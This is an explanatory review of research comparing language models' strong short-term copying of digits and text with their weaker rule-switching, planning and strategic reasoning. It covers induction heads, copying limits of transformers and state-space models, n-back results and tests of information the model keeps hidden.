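# Superhuman Memory and Weaker Strategic Reasoning in AI Systems

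## Memory, control, planning and strategy defined

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can repeat lists far longer than a person can hold in mind. But in many tests they have done worse than people at noticing that a rule has changed, planning a sequence of moves and adjusting a strategy to an opponent. Psychologists studied these abilities in people long before anyone tested machines for them, and many of the tests researchers now give language models are adapted from theirs.

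A single model can have strong memory and weak control. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen2-72B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. The model repeated strings of 50 digits without error, while an adult typically manages about seven. It also had to sort cards by the number, colour or shape of the symbols on them. The only feedback was "right" or "wrong" after each card, and the rule changed without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Qwen2-72B sorted 32% of the cards correctly, about the same as picking one of the three rules at random for each card, while healthy adults sorted 77% correctly. The model rarely settled firmly on any rule, so it mostly did not make the mistake that is more common in people, which is to keep using the old rule after a change.

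### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to these systems, write this as a function, which in words comes to:

P(next token | all earlier tokens) = f(all earlier tokens; θ)

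Here f is the network and θ is its parameters, typically billions of numbers adjusted during training. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The "earlier tokens" therefore include the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The context window is the limit on how much of this text the model can process at once. The model can use only information in its parameters or in the window, so once a fact found only in the window drops out, the model can no longer use it.

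Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design built around an operation called self-attention. For each position in the text, the network compares that position with the earlier ones, gives each earlier position a weight, and combines information from them in proportion to the weights. It can therefore access the first digit of a long list as directly as the last. Psychologists use "attention" to mean something different, a person's ability to stay on a task and shut out distractions. A network that uses self-attention may or may not have much of this ability.

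Training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". A good model assigns a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes". After each guess, a separate program changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples and on human judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. During an ordinary test the parameters stay fixed, so the model can pick up a card-sorting rule only from the text in its window. Ye and colleagues call this ability in-context learning.

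Models often do better on reasoning problems when the prompt asks them to work step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out such steps before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. The steps are tokens like any others, so they take up room in the context window and can affect the answer only while they stay there.

That last condition involves the harness, the software around a model. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as the part of an agent system that determines how the model receives context, uses tools and maintains state. The harness hardly matters in a test with one question and one answer, but in a game of several hundred moves it determines what information the model still has at move 300. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every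 move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products instead keep earlier reasoning available on later turns (retained reasoning) and replace old parts of a conversation with a condensed version when it grows too long (compaction). The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but it has different information to work with. A low score in a long game is therefore not enough to tell whether the problem lies in the model or the harness.

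### Five abilities, from repeating to bargaining

Repeating a phone number that someone has just read out takes short-term memory. Aben and colleagues (2012), in *About the Distinction between Working Memory and Short-Term Memory*, define this as a system for holding items such as digits, words or names for a brief period. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that short-term memory in humans lasts roughly 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal and holds about seven chunks of information by the classic estimate, or four by a later one.

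Saying a number backwards requires working memory as well as short-term memory, because the listener has to reorder the digits while holding them. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (Norris, 2017) describes working memory as a "mental workspace" whose contents a person can manipulate and update. Psychologists often use "working memory" and "short-term memory" interchangeably, which causes some confusion in discussions of language models. De Langis and colleagues, for example, count forward repetition as a working-memory task. Under the stricter definition, Qwen2-72B's repetition of 50 digits demonstrates short-term memory but doesn't show how well the model can manipulate the information it holds.

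Cognitive control is the ability to ignore distractions, stop automatic responses and switch rules. A person uses it to dial a number while a colleague reads other numbers aloud, or to resist the habit of keeping right after driving off a ferry from France into England. Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, divide a closely related ability, which they call attention control, into keeping a goal active, resisting interference and letting go of outdated information. The driver needs all three at once. *Explaining Children's Life Outcomes* uses "cognitive control" more broadly, as another name for executive functions, the whole family of abilities by which people direct their own thinking, including working memory. The narrower sense is more useful for language models because the question is whether good memory comes with good control.

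Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Someone who has to collect a parcel, buy bread and reach the station by six must realise before setting out that the post office closes first, and order the stops accordingly. In the psychologist Adele Diamond's model, which *Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* summarises, planning is a higher executive function that draws on working memory, inhibition (stopping a response) and flexibility (switching rules). So a failure to plan can come from a problem with one of these functions. The traveller may have reasoned badly, or may have reasoned well but lost track of a stop. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reports results on a set of unfamiliar games, describes planning as including course correction when new information appears.

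Strategic reasoning means choosing actions whose value depends on later events or on other players, and revising the choice as evidence arrives. In a bargain, for example, the price a seller should ask depends on what the buyer will do next, while the buyer is guessing about the seller in the same way. Each refusal is evidence that may call for a different approach. Planning a route is different because the route does not change in response to the planning. Strategic reasoning does not require an opponent, since a shopkeeper who orders stock in March for a summer that may turn out cold faces the same kind of problem.

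Devetag and Warglien (2003), in *Games and Phone Numbers*, use a small game that isolates the part of strategy that involves reasoning about other players. One player chooses A or B while the opponent chooses C or D. A always pays the player 60. B pays 80 if the opponent chooses C and only 10 if the opponent chooses D, so it looks like a gamble. But the opponent earns 20 from C and 10 from D whatever the player does, so the opponent will choose C and B will pay 80. In an earlier experiment, 70% of the people in the player's position took the safe 60. When the experimenters asked people what the opponent was likely to do before they chose, the share who chose B rose from 30% to about 70%. The payoff table had all the numbers people needed, but many had not looked at it from the opponent's point of view.

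### Why good memory raises expectations

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* recounts that when a group takes a large battery of cognitive tests, a single factor of general ability explains much of the difference between individuals. Working memory correlates especially closely with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on specific knowledge. Most people would probably expect someone who can repeat 50 digits to cope with a card-sorting game, and they could easily expect the same of a machine.

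The human evidence supports this expectation more strongly for some abilities than for others. Researchers express such links as correlations, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they move in perfect step. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, analysed the scores of 262 adults and found that working memory had a very strong relation to fluid intelligence but a negligible one to two tests of ignoring a conflicting signal. Earlier studies that they review found a correlation of around 0.30 between working memory and switching between task rules, and some found moderate links with inhibition, so the size of the connection to cognitive control is unsettled.

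Simple repetition is an even weaker guide. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, the ability to hold a set of task rules in mind correlated at 0.57 with a test of fluid intelligence, significantly higher than repeating digits did. Devetag and Warglien compared the digit scores of 67 students with their choices in three strategic games, including the one above, and found a correlation of 0.287. The link is real, but the two rankings share about 8% of their variation (0.287 squared). The students also had no time limit and could see the games throughout, which probably weakened the effect of memory.

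Psychologists disagree about why working memory and reasoning scores correlate in people. Lee and Engle argue that working-memory tests predict reasoning largely because they require attention control, and less because they require storage. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute the correlation to a capacity for building and updating temporary links, such as the link between an item and its place in a list. On either account, a person's good memory score is evidence of a further ability that also helps with reasoning. A transformer may achieve the same score in a different way, in which case the score is not evidence of that ability. Ye and colleagues raise this as a general problem for psychological tests of language models, because a construct such as working memory may not mean the same thing in a machine as in a person. The gap between the two halves of Qwen2-72B's performance is real, but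 the human correlations alone were not a good reason to expect no gap.

### Moravec's paradox and "jagged intelligence"

Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that computers could already play board games and do well on intelligence tests but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. He argued that seeing and walking feel effortless because hundreds of millions of years of selection refined them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, only partly fits language models. Digit repetition and card sorting are both abstract tasks that a researcher can set in text, and evolution does not obviously favour one over the other.

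The newer phrase "jagged intelligence" fits the case better. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted it on 25 July 2024 to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems and still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. In a note for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the phrase's likely source to a 2023 paper on a "jagged technological frontier". One of that paper's authors pointed out the connection to Karpathy within minutes, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the paper. Mitchell thinks the important point is that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people but does not in AI systems. The phrase describes this pattern but does not explain it or establish whether the weaknesses are permanent.

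Those low points are disputed. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had reported human-level performance on the same card-sorting test ten months before De Langis and colleagues presented their results. The models have also changed. Qwen2-72B was two years old by 2026, and in September of that year ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline, using a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra scored much lower with a simpler harness that carried forward only the notes the model selected. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

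## Why language models repeat long sequences exactly

A transformer can repeat a list without memorising it, because the list stays in the context window while the model writes its copy, unless the harness has dropped it. At each step, the model only has to find the last few tokens it has written earlier in the text and output the token that followed them there.

Suppose the model is repeating the list 7 3 9 1 4 3 8 2 and has written 7 3 so far. The digit 3 occurs twice in the list, once before 9 and once before 8, so 3 alone does not determine the next digit. The pair 7 3 occurs only once, before 9, so the model writes 9. It then uses the pair 3 9 to find the next digit.

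A longer list requires a longer match. A string of 50 random digits has 1,225 pairs of positions, and each pair has a one in ten chance of holding the same digit, so on average about 122 pairs match on one digit. About 12 pairs match on two digits in a row, about 1 on three, and about 0.1 on four. A model that matches on four digits can therefore copy roughly nine out of ten such strings without an ambiguous match.

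The procedure only works forwards. When the model has to repeat the list backwards, the digits it has just written appear in the opposite order in the original, and the digit it needs next comes before them. This may partly explain why de Langis and colleagues found more errors on backward lists than on forward ones.

### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several self-attention units, called attention heads, that run in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together carry out the matching. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about the earlier token into the network's record for the later one. In the list above, the record for 9 then includes the fact that a 3 came before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, starts from the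 latest token, 3, and gives most weight to records that contain a preceding 3. It finds 9 and 8 and makes both more probable. Heads that carry forward information about several earlier tokens can narrow the choice to 9.

This requires at least two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the model can't match the later 3 to the record for 9 until the earlier head has added the preceding 3 to that record.

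This circuit forms early in ordinary training, without being programmed in. Olsson and colleagues found that it appears at the same point in training as the model gets sharply better at using earlier text. The rule works on any tokens, so random digits are no harder for it than words. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small models, the models became worse at using earlier text. They also suspected that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence for this was mainly correlational.

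*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later provided causal evidence on exact copying from four larger models, with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The study separated attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words, and disabled each group by replacing its output with an average. Without its token-copying heads, Meta's Llama-2-7b failed to copy lists of random tokens, though it could still translate words and copy English ones. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence that the prompt asked it to repeat, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Random digits have no word meaning to copy, so a model that repeats 50 of them presumably relies on the token-copying heads.

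The same matching affects how models use ordinary text. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) changed the answer in each passage accompanying a set of trivia questions. A small transformer gave the altered answer 16.4% of the time when prompted with the question, and 73.8% of the time when the prompt ended instead with the four words that came just before the answer in the passage.

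### How much a fixed-size memory can copy

The main formal result on copying comes from Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*. They construct a transformer with two layers that encodes each run of n tokens, attends to the earlier place where the latest run occurred, and outputs the token that followed. It can only go wrong if the same run occurs twice in the original. For a random string of L symbols drawn from an alphabet of D, they prove that

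chance of an error < L² / Dⁿ

For 50 digits and a match of six, the bound is 2,500 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.25%. Each digit added to the match divides the bound by ten but requires only a fixed increase in the network's width. The length of string the network can copy therefore grows exponentially with its width.

Jelassi and colleagues compare this with state-space models, a class in which they include older recurrent networks. These models read a text one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory. They therefore need less compute on long texts than a transformer, which stores a record for every token and has to consult more records as the text grows. But after reading a list, a state-space model has only the current state of its memory, so it can produce at most as many different copies as the memory has possible states. There are 10⁵⁰ possible lists of 50 digits, and telling them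 all apart takes 50 × log₂10, or about 166 bits. A model with less than about 165 bits of memory must fail on more than half of random lists. With 156 bits it can succeed on at most about one in a thousand, because each missing bit halves the number of lists it can distinguish.

In practice 166 bits is tiny. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a memory of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So the proof alone doesn't establish that real state-space models will copy badly, and the existence of a good transformer doesn't establish that training will find it. They ran experiments on both points:

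- They trained networks of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, a state-space model.
- They trained networks on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. A transformer with the position scheme used in the proof stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000.
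- They planted repeated runs in the strings. This transformer's accuracy held for repeats of up to four letters and began to fall at five, which suggests that it was matching on about five.
- They gave ready-trained language models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, at 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, at 2.8 billion.

The state-space models did well on the lookup task when the prompt gave the search key before the text. They could then ignore everything that did not match the key. They have difficulty keeping a whole text available for a question that comes afterwards.

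Lindqvist and Orvieto's results from November 2026 suggest that training accounts for much of this difficulty. They studied linear attention, a newer family of designs that also has a fixed-size memory, and found that the number of tokens a network can copy grows in proportion to the size of its memory. A network can copy about one random token for every 30 numbers stored in memory, which is far below the theoretical limit but still useful. A single layer trained only to copy got about 3,700 of 4,096 random tokens right.

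Ordinary training left most of this capacity unused. A linear-attention model trained on web text got 56% of tokens right when copying a 2,048-token passage, against 95.4% for a comparable transformer. At 4,096 tokens it scored about 50%, roughly the same as when it had not seen the passage. Extra training on copying raised the 4,096-token score to 99.8% but made the model much worse at predicting unseen text. In these tests the researchers supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, so one mistake could not cause the next. By their measure, only 1.7% of tokens in web text reward this kind of exact recall, so training on such text does little to teach it, though a transformer seems to learn it from the same text.

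### Hybrid models

Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining the two designs, and several developers have since done so. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers with a fixed-size memory for every layer of full attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that the combination can do a task that neither part can do alone. The task is like the game with a ball under one of several cups, in that the model has to follow a series of swaps and then fetch the item at the final position. The proof that a transformer alone fails rests on an unproven but standard assumption in complexity theory.

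In hybrids, exact recall seems to depend mostly on the attention layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two small hybrids read a context, then deleted either the attention records or the fixed-size memory before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving an item when they had only the attention records, but retrieved nothing when they had only the fixed-size memory. However, the fixed-size memory alone was mostly enough for them to follow an instruction to answer in a particular language. With only the attention records, they almost never followed the instruction, even though they could still name the language.

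*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that hybrid models retrieved information almost perfectly when as few as 15% of their attention heads were intact, but failed when none were. Attention may not do all of the retrieval, however. In four hybrids examined in *The Key Handoff* (2026), fixed-memory layers after the last attention layer could look up an item in their own memory.

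### The contrast with human memory

A person who hears a list of digits cannot go back to it. De Langis and colleagues note that each item vanishes immediately, that the memory of it decays quickly, and that other items easily interfere with it. A transformer still has an unchanged record of the first digit when it writes the fiftieth. Jelassi and colleagues remark that people can hold only short sequences in mind but can translate entire novels if they can look back at the text. A transformer looks back at every step, which a digit-span test doesn't let people do. Repeating 50 digits is a real ability, but it is more like copying from a page than reciting from memory.

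Fixed-size memories behave somewhat more like human ones. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that accuracy declined gradually as they added items, which they attribute to interference. Three of their designs copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, though two others were more accurate at the beginning. Afendulev and colleagues used a test from research on false memories in people, with a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream". The hybrids often answered that "sleep" had been on the list when they could use only the fixed-size memory, but correctly rejected it when they could use only the attention records.

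### Where copying breaks down

Matching can fail when the text repeats itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 letters to copy. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often made long runs of a single letter too long or too short. Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters when asked for 300 b's. Every position in a run of b's matches every other, so the model can't use the match to work out how many are left.

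In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report lower scores for three of the same models, often well below 50% on longer inputs. Unlike the random letters that models copied almost perfectly, the material in this study was deliberately repetitive, such as strings of two symbols and lists of readings from oscillating experiments. Using only two symbols makes matching much harder even without deliberate repetition. A random string of 1,000 zeros and ones has about one pair of places that share 19 symbols in a row, whereas a string of 50 random digits has about one pair that share three. With length held fixed, accuracy fell as the researchers increased the repetition.

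A model could instead copy by position, taking the 40th token of the original for the 40th token of the copy. Wen and colleagues examined the attention patterns of a small transformer and concluded that it used both matching and position, neither reliably. A positional rule is hard to learn with RoPE, the most common way of giving a transformer information about word order, because the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the list. Wen and colleagues tried a scheme that numbers tokens by row and column, so that a token and its copy on the next line share a column. After extra training on copying, a 1.4-billion-parameter model using this scheme copied 92% of strings exactly in a test at four times the maximum training length. An otherwise matching RoPE model with the same extra training copied none. Guo and colleagues also got perfect copying of repetitive strings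 from a two-layer network by changing how it handles position. So the trouble with repetition does not seem to be a limit of transformers in general.

Small errors also add up over long copies. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that if a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, its chance of copying T tokens without a mistake is roughly (1−ε)ᵀ. With one error per thousand tokens, a model copies 50 tokens perfectly 95% of the time but 3,000 tokens only 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 50 digits is weak evidence that the model can copy a list of several thousand. The formula simplifies by treating every token as equally risky. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) reports that errors cluster where the model's preference for the correct token is already narrow.

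Accuracy can also fall sharply when a text is longer than those the model saw in training. The accuracy of Lindqvist and Orvieto's transformer fell from 95.4% to 33% when the original and the copy together exceeded its 4,096-token training window. After extra training on copying, it copied passages of 4,096 tokens perfectly but scored 3% at 8,192. The linear-attention model's accuracy declined more gradually and was still 62% at 16,384 tokens after its own copy training. A transformer keeps a record of every token, but it cannot copy reliably if it has not learned to find the right record at that distance.

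A related difficulty is finding an item buried in a long, mostly irrelevant text. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, hid a seven-digit number at one of eight depths in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Their standard transformer, with 1.7 billion parameters and pretraining on 4,096-token texts, scored 49.7% on average. A version trained with an added component that can point directly to an earlier token and copy it scored only 54.8% with full attention. In a model whose ordinary attention covered just the latest 256 tokens, the component raised the score from 14.3% to 99.4%. These averages combine all depths, so they do not show whether the middle of a text was harder than its ends. The models are also far smaller than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in Guo and colleagues' test.

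## What memory tests show and what they leave out

Repeating a list is the simplest of five tests that psychologists use to measure memory over short periods. The other four require people to manipulate the items or do another task while remembering them. Researchers have given all five tests to language models. Models from 2024 often did worse on tests that required more than repetition, but several newer models do almost as well on those tests as on repetition.

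### Reversing digits

In a forward digit span test, a person who hears 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7 repeats the digits in that order. In a backward test, the right answer is 7, 9, 1, 8, 2, 5. De Langis and colleagues gave both tests to six models from 2024, a small and a large version of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score, so the researchers wrote thirty variants of each prompt and averaged the results.

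All six models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly. When they had to reverse only 15, accuracy ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B (70 billion). People can reverse about five digits on average, and hardly anyone can reverse 15, so most of the models still did better than people. The models could clearly hold 15 digits, so the reversing must have caused their errors.

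*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a much larger group of 54 models, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, with published human data and found the same pattern. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people. They reversed three digits correctly 61% of the time, against 96% for people. The difference between forward and backward scores was much smaller among the nine largest models that answered directly, though still larger than in people.

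Newer models do far better. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and 50 people on lists of up to 20 digits. The people averaged 6.9 digits forwards and 5.9 backwards. Every model reached 20 forwards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 20 backwards. So did Qwen3-8B, even without written reasoning, although it is about the same size as Qwen2-7B, which could not reverse 15 digits. Only Llama 3 8B, from 2024, did much worse backwards, averaging 9.1.

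### Remembering while doing something else

Operation span mixes arithmetic with items to remember. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gives the example "(3 × 4) + 11 = 20? BEAR" from the original 1989 version. The person judges whether the equation is correct, which it isn't, and memorises the word. After several such pairs, the person recalls all the words. Reading span works the same way with sentences. A person might decide whether "Sometimes I catch myself swimming blankly at the wall" makes sense, and then memorise "dress".

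The last of the five tests, n-back, presents letters one at a time, and the person decides whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters K, T, K, R, only the second K is a match. The person has to keep the latest two letters in mind and replace the older one at every step.

De Langis and colleagues reported these accuracies, with human estimates that they took from separate studies:

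| Test | Six models of 2024 | People (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits forwards | 99–100% | 0% |
| 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 1-back | 76–99% | 98% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

The models scored well above people on operation and reading span. People have to do sums or read sentences between the words, which takes up attention they would otherwise use to rehearse the words. A model can still look up the words in its context window after any number of sums. Hou and colleagues got the opposite result on operation span, with models scoring 58% and people 76%, probably because their group included many very small models. The 33 models that could recall at least half the letters from the shortest lists averaged about the same as people.

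Larger models tended to have larger spans, but with only six models, the correlation of 0.82 between parameter count and mean span was barely statistically significant. On n-back, the small Gemma and Qwen models beat their larger versions at every level. Qwen2-7B was the worst of the six at reversing digits and at reading span, yet the best at 2-back and 3-back. So these tests do not seem to measure a single capacity in models.

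De Langis and colleagues also tested whether writing out intermediate steps would help three small reasoning models. Doing so raised some of the weaker backward scores but did not improve reading span. Most of the errors occurred when the reasoning kept repeating itself or included invented material.

### What n-back errors mean

N-back is the only memory test in the table on which people matched or beat most of the models. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5, Dongyu Gong and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply from 1-back to 3-back. They concluded that the model had a working-memory limit of about three items, similar to a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024) argued in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that many such errors come from misunderstanding the instructions.

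Each model had to name the earlier letter before answering, which showed what letter it was using for the comparison. Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time at 2-back, because it kept comparing each letter with the one immediately before it. If a person did this, an experimenter would explain the rules again. Gemma 2 27B started with the right rule but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the list. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back, and still did so 72% of the time at 10-back when the prompt included worked examples of the easier versions.

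The raw percentages can also be misleading. In the lists Hu and Lewis used, 8 of 24 letters were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67%. If the lists behind the table had a similar mix, four of the six models scored barely above that at 3-back.

Misunderstanding explains only some of these failures. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that most followed the right rule but still got worse as the distance increased. Their errors were concentrated on lures, which are letters that match an item close to the right position. At 2-back, the typical model wrongly answered "match" to 79% of the nearest lures, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. People are also especially prone to this mistake.

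When models missed a true match, their most important attention heads were on the right letter in all but 7% to 16% of cases, so misdirected attention probably doesn't explain most of the misses. The models' internal activations also contained the information needed to reject lures. A simple classifier that read those activations could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely distinguished them.

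Gong then tested two changes to the models. Sharpening their attention had almost no effect. Weakening the information about the letters at the other positions improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons, and Qwen2.5-14B then did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back. This is good evidence that the models find the right letter but then confuse it with others when they use it. Some psychologists explain the limits of human working memory by a similar kind of interference. Weakening the other letters is not a practical fix, because the researcher has to know the right letter.

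Several newer models do well on n-back. Across 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, Wang and colleagues found that people scored 87%, GPT-5.4 scored 93% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98%. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect even without written reasoning. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 32%, which rose to 62% when the prompt described how a human participant takes the test. Another Qwen model scored zero, which is worse than guessing between "same" and "different", so its answers were probably in the wrong format.

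The same study included a test of updating that is closer to everyday life. Participants read, for example, that Alice lives in New York and later that she has moved to Boston, and they have to keep track of where a growing number of people live. Human participants tracked 6.8 people on average, and GPT-5.4 tracked 8.8. One Qwen reasoning model tracked only 4.6, despite perfect scores on digit span and n-back.

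### The 2024 intelligence-test results

The idea that models have exceptional working memory also draws on *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* by Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024). They gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test on which the average person scores 100 on each index. On the Working Memory Index, the models scored from 95 to 150, and nine of the ten were at or above the 99.5th percentile. Verbal comprehension scores ranged from 89 to 145. On perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles, the six models that could process images scored from 50 to 81.

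These scores are weaker evidence about memory than they seem. The longest list any model repeated in order had nine digits, and 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can also repeat that many. All ten models reached this length, including Gemini Nano, which could reverse only three digits. The Working Memory Index also combines digit span with mental arithmetic. Nine models had the top digit-span score, so the differences between their index scores, which ranged from 139 to 150, came entirely from arithmetic. The researchers acknowledged that presenting the questions as text sometimes gave the models an advantage, because they could see the whole question while answering.

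The low perceptual scores come from 2024 versions of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, compared with 50 for its predecessor.

### Is "superhuman memory" the right description?

The material stayed in the models' context windows in all these tests, as it does in simple repetition. Hou and colleagues warn that these scores are not estimates of capacity.

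A fairer comparison might be with a person who has the list on paper and can reverse it by reading from right to left. By that standard, the 2024 models were no better than people at repeating digits and clearly worse at reversing them. GPT-5.4 would roughly match a careful person at both but be much faster.

A task can be hard for a model even when all the text is visible. The n-back models made mistakes with every letter in view. These mistakes show that the models had trouble using the information, not remembering it.

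Wang and colleagues also took the list away and had each model answer only from notes it had saved in four slots. Qwen3-8B's forward span fell from 20 digits to 8 without written reasoning, and to 7 with it. GPT-5.4 still managed 19 digits forwards and 12 backwards. The instructions were to store one to three items in each slot, which allows at most 12 digits, so GPT-5.4 must have put more than three in some slots. This makes its result hard to interpret as a memory span.

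"Superhuman" accurately describes the model's scores, but the model still has the list when it answers, while the person has to remember it, so the word is misleading if it suggests that the model has a larger version of the human ability.

### Numbers that nobody wrote down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* that a real test of working memory must use information that appears nowhere in the text, such as a number that someone has thought of but not said. They tested 17 models this way.

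In the first experiment, the prompt asked the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The researchers supplied a reply in which the model said that it had done so. They then asked, in 200 separate runs for each number, whether that was the number. If *p*₁ is the share of runs in which the model said yes to 1, *p*₂ the share for 2, and so on, a model that had settled on a number should satisfy

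*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₀ = 1

Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05 because they almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to 1, but its total was 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and 0.005 with a range of 1 to 40. Even a total of exactly 1 would not prove that a model had chosen a number, since answering yes at random one time in ten gives the same total.

The second experiment was like twenty questions. The model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that it had no object in mind. But when every question named the object, it still contradicted itself in 158 games. Most of the failures therefore seem to have another cause, perhaps inconsistent judgements about size and weight.

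The third experiment used a number trick. The model had to silently choose four numbers, then duplicate, move and discard them as instructed. If it followed the steps correctly, the last two numbers left would be the same. Without writing out the steps, the best model succeeded 26% of the time. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and OpenAI's o3-mini in 97%, but the newer o4-mini succeeded in only 36%.

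One reply to these results is that written reasoning is the model's workspace. A model that writes "my number is 7" where the user can't see it can consult that note later, as long as the harness keeps it. The number-guessing experiment gave the models no chance to write a number down before the question.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested the reply directly. Four open-weight models each chose a secret word and answered a player's guesses. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the clues and included the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed that word and rejected the rest.

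The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the harness discarded their reasoning after each turn, and in 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning. Four add-on memory systems, designed mainly to store and retrieve facts from the conversation, did not help; pass rates with them were 0% to 14%.

The failures have a logical explanation. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit everything said so far, and the player guesses J. The right answer depends on which word the model chose. If the model has only the public conversation, it has the same information in both cases, so it can't reliably give the right answer in each. Baldelli and colleagues present this as a general impossibility proof. The one exception is a model that picks the same word in every game, since it could work out the word again each time.

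In a second, harder task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. Keeping the reasoning raised the pass rate from 12% to 16% for one model and from 14% to 82% for another. Keeping all of it takes a lot of space, but a private note, usually under 100 tokens, worked about as well for most of the models, as long as the harness made the model update it every turn.

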